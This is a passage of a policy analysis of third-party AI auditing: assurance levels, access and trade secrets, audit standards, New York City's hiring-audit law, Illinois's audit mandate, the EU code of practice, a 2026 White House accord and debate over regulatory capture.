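| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
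| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

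After three weeks of testing, an auditor at AAL-1 might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-2 might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A company could describe either result as "passing an independent audit". The levels are useful mainly because readers could ask which one the auditor reached.

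In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They intend AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic that autumn seems to have gone beyond AAL-1 in some ways. The table's account of what auditors can detect is expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested it by planting faults in a frontier company and counting how many auditors find at each level.

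The costs are also uncertain. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could easily afford any of them, but they would be a greater burden for a small company. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules introduced after Enron. They also warn that vague, sweeping "ethics audits" could be expensive for start-ups. These costs are a good reason to reserve the deepest audits for systems that could do the most harm, but not to exempt those systems. Brundage and colleagues also point out that optional audits give careless companies an advantage over the careful ones that pay for them.

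Delay is a harder problem than cost. An audit that takes months may describe a model the company has already replaced, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a launch, once or twice a year. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. This would reduce the need to hold up every release for a full audit, but it would require permanent access, which is harder to get than access for three weeks of testing.

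### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reasons to protect some information. A competitor could save years of work by copying a model's weights, and criminals could use details of its safeguards to evade them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material on company premises or on devices the company monitors. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

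Software can also let an auditor test a model without copying it or showing the company the tests. OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models not in commercial use. The US standards agency NIST has a simpler arrangement for face recognition, in which companies submit compiled software and NIST runs it on photographs the companies cannot see.

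Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed, in fields from finance to nursing homes, gave auditors some confidential information. Trade secrets therefore justify controlling access but not refusing it. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. An auditor barred from testing the chatbot's filter, for example, might report that nobody should rely on it.

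These measures protect secrets during an audit but do not settle what the auditor can publish afterwards. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic in October 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Raji and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving regulators fuller access. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly releases a summary of the evidence on a new medical device without the confidential parts of the application.

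The US board that inspects accounting firms keeps certain faults secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. That gives the firm a reason to act, but a similar rule for the medicine chatbot could leave patients following dangerous advice for a year. It would be better to publish the failure rate immediately and withhold the details that would help somebody misuse the system.

### Standards and box-ticking

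Reviewers also need a clear question. Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether, for example, an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?" Without an agreed standard, a company can look for an auditor whose standard suits it, and honest auditors will disagree. In one study Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspectors more accurate and consistent.

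Detailed rules can encourage what Raji and colleagues call a "compliance mentality", in which auditors tick boxes and stop developing the skill to handle unusual cases. The evidence they review is mixed. Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. But in ten places that introduced restaurant grades, inspectors spent time on grading that they could have spent on more serious hazards, and the grades were inflated and inconsistent.

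A sensible audit would probably include both fixed tests, which let people compare companies, and time for auditors to investigate whatever worried them. Fixed tests alone would probably have missed Smart Check's bias against parents.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to bring more perspectives and fewer conflicts of interest, but warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. A rule requiring frontier models to pass today's tests for new risks could therefore lock in bad tests.

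### What became of the proposals in *Outsider Oversight*

Raji and colleagues warned in 2022 that an audit may be little better than self-review if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and can ignore the results. They proposed several institutions to prevent this.

One proposal was a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, open to anyone, so that auditors could start with the systems that attracted the most reports. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of their next inspections. But people in poorer areas are less likely to complain about problems such as bad streets, so a system that only counted complaints would overlook some of those most at risk. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. Those reports come from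 the companies, so the laws do little for a parent wrongly flagged by a welfare model.

Raji and colleagues also wanted an oversight board that would set rules for auditors and punish those who broke them. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The idea has reached Congress in a different form. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a draft of the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether a similar scheme could work there.

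Licensing could make the shortage of auditors worse. Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation by a professional body, because research on other occupations suggests that licensing reduces the number of people who can do the work, and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They wanted journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be eligible as well as academics. In California, two legislators announced in June 2026 that they would amend their bills to work together on standards for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

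Another proposal was to give vetted auditors access to systems and protect them from legal threats. Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram had threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers, including some at nonprofits, request data from the largest online platforms. It does not give them similar access to AI systems in general.

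Raji and colleagues wanted a register of audit reports, open to the public or to people who applied for access. This would stop companies from hiding bad results and let researchers see how often audits find problems. The United States has no national register of AI audits. Governments have been more willing to require companies to report on themselves than to give outsiders a right to inspect their systems.

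### Current rules compared

The table covers five sets of rules and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Rule | Who reviews | Who chooses and pays | What reviewers see | What is published | What can be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | One or more qualified experts, for all but the lowest-impact systems | The department using the system | What the department provides | The review or a plain-language summary, before launch | The Treasury Board oversees compliance, but reviewers cannot block a system |
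| US memo on agencies' use of AI | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system | The agency | The impact assessment | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers | The agency must stop a non-compliant high-impact use, unless it grants a waiver |
| New York City's hiring law | An auditor with no stake in the tool | The employer or vendor | Data on whom the tool selected or how it scored them | A summary on the employer's website | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation, but no required result |
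| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer | All necessary materials, under confidentiality rules | The developer's safety framework | Penalties similar to those in California and New York |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent evaluators of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | The model and information needed to test it | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks | The code is voluntary, but the Commission can fine companies or restrict models under the AI Act |
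| White House accord | An external auditor, an internal team and a board committee | The company | Not specified | No stated duty to publish the audit | Nothing |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score a system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At level two and above, the department must consult a qualified expert from a government body, university, nonprofit or contracted company, and at the highest level it must consult at least two. Deloitte's paid review of Smart Check would probably have satisfied this rule. The directive also requires the department to publish the review before launch, which is more useful because critics can respond while the department can still easily change its plans.

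The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo covers uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The reviewer must be separate from the system's developers but not from the agency that wants to use it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, but the agency must report the waiver and publish a summary. This arrangement resembles the first step in Green's institutional oversight, without the public vote.

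### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited within the past year and must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, women's impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7.

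The law requires the employer to publish that figure but sets no minimum, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool is unfair to disabled applicants or whether the people it picks are good at the job, so an employer can complete every required step and still use a tool that fails to pick good workers.

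For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that applicants should receive. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the tool may conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot easily check whether that is correct.

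The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and the city's telephone hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

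It is not yet possible to tell from New York's law how often audits find serious bias, because so few reports have been published and there is no way to know how the employers that published them differ from the rest.

### Illinois and the value of an approval

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California and New York laws do not require this, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical. The Illinois bill passed by 110 to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, with the support of AI companies, according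 to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

The auditor must check whether the company followed its own safety plan, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The makers of the medicine chatbot could fail an audit if they had promised to withdraw any version with an error rate above 1 in 1,000, but if they had promised only to "review dosing answers regularly", they could pass while the chatbot kept recommending dangerous doses. Rules about what a plan must cover can limit this problem, but the auditor can still hold the company only to what its plan promises.

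CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law leaves open who will perform the audits. Accounting firms could probably supply people who can check whether a company followed its procedures. They would need help judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon, and few people can do that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors. The delay until 2028 also gives firms time to train staff, but developers face no compulsory audit until then.

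Audits can also protect a company from blame. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in letting an audited company show a court that it took reasonable care. That seems fair if the auditors examined the right things thoroughly, but a company might get the same protection from a much weaker audit. An early version of SB 813, one of the California bills, would have helped certified developers defend themselves against some lawsuits.

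Companies can also use a favourable result to distract from a different problem. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which advertised its face recognition as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The accuracy claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected people's photographs.

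Courts and customers should treat an approval as evidence only about what the auditor examined. Three weeks of testing a chatbot for cyberattacks would not be a defence against a claim from a patient harmed by following its advice. Publishing the scope and assurance level with every approval would make it harder to misuse approvals as a defence and would cost very little.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

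The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must let independent outside evaluators test the models most likely to cause large-scale harm. A model is exempt if it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act's human-oversight rule is separate and concerns high-risk uses.

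The second exception allows for the scarcity of evaluators, but a company can also benefit from it by searching badly. The EU's AI Office could improve it by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, so that a company could not claim to have found none when several were available.

Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still have to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about these models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. These are the strongest powers in the table, and the company neither chose nor pays the body that holds them. They are very new, so there is little evidence yet about how the Commission will use them.

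### The White House accord

The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements for frontier AI. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a process for companies to give national security agencies early access to their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government would have no authority to approve or block a launch. Leading companies agreed to the details in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish those details, including which models the process covers, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

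On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
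2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design has some strengths. The auditor reports to the board, so managers cannot simply ignore an unwelcome report, and the committee can order a fix. But the board also has a duty to the company's shareholders, a fix may be expensive, and nobody outside the company can compel one. The accord acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but for now it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called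 the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce technical controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's looser wording about the boards: each company "will aim" to have an independent committee review its compliance by the same date.

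The companies therefore have four weeks to find auditors, and there are very few in the field. They could meet the deadline by hiring someone they already know, or a large firm with little experience of frontier models. The auditors may also start a month before the standards they are supposed to check are ready. This could be useful if the companies ask them what the standards should contain, but an auditor who helps write a company's rules may be slow to notice what the rules leave out.

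Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, keep every promise with a deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later. The deadlines also do not specify how much access the auditor must have, so a company could choose anything from a few weeks of testing to something close to AAL-3.

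In November, Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services, so it stands to gain from stricter rules about who can provide them. The question is still a good one, and the accord's four layers leave it unanswered.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed requiring frontier companies to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in-house. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

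This plan includes a legal duty to let outsiders in and a government able to act on what they find, both of which the accord lacks. The wait of 60 to 90 days would also give evaluators time to examine a model before the company used it to build another. But that is barely long enough for an audit at AAL-2, and much would depend on whether evaluators could extend the wait if they found something worrying.

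David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies sometimes welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them, and a regulator that depends on an industry's experts may come to see problems as the industry does. Both are risks in AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models.

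The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Compulsory testing could favour rich companies if it applied to everyone, since a $1 million audit would burden a start-up far more than it would Anthropic. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by covering only large developers, as the state laws do. The waiting period would be an odd way for a leading company to protect itself, because it would slow whoever had just built a much stronger model and give rivals time to catch up. A power to block training would also apply to Anthropic.

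Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. The companies that helped settle the government's unpublished review process in August know which models it covers, and a smaller competitor may not. When rules are public, outsiders can at least see whom they favour. To judge whether a bill amounts to capture, it would help to know who writes the tests, who can appoint and dismiss the evaluators, and whether the government can act on a finding when the largest companies object.
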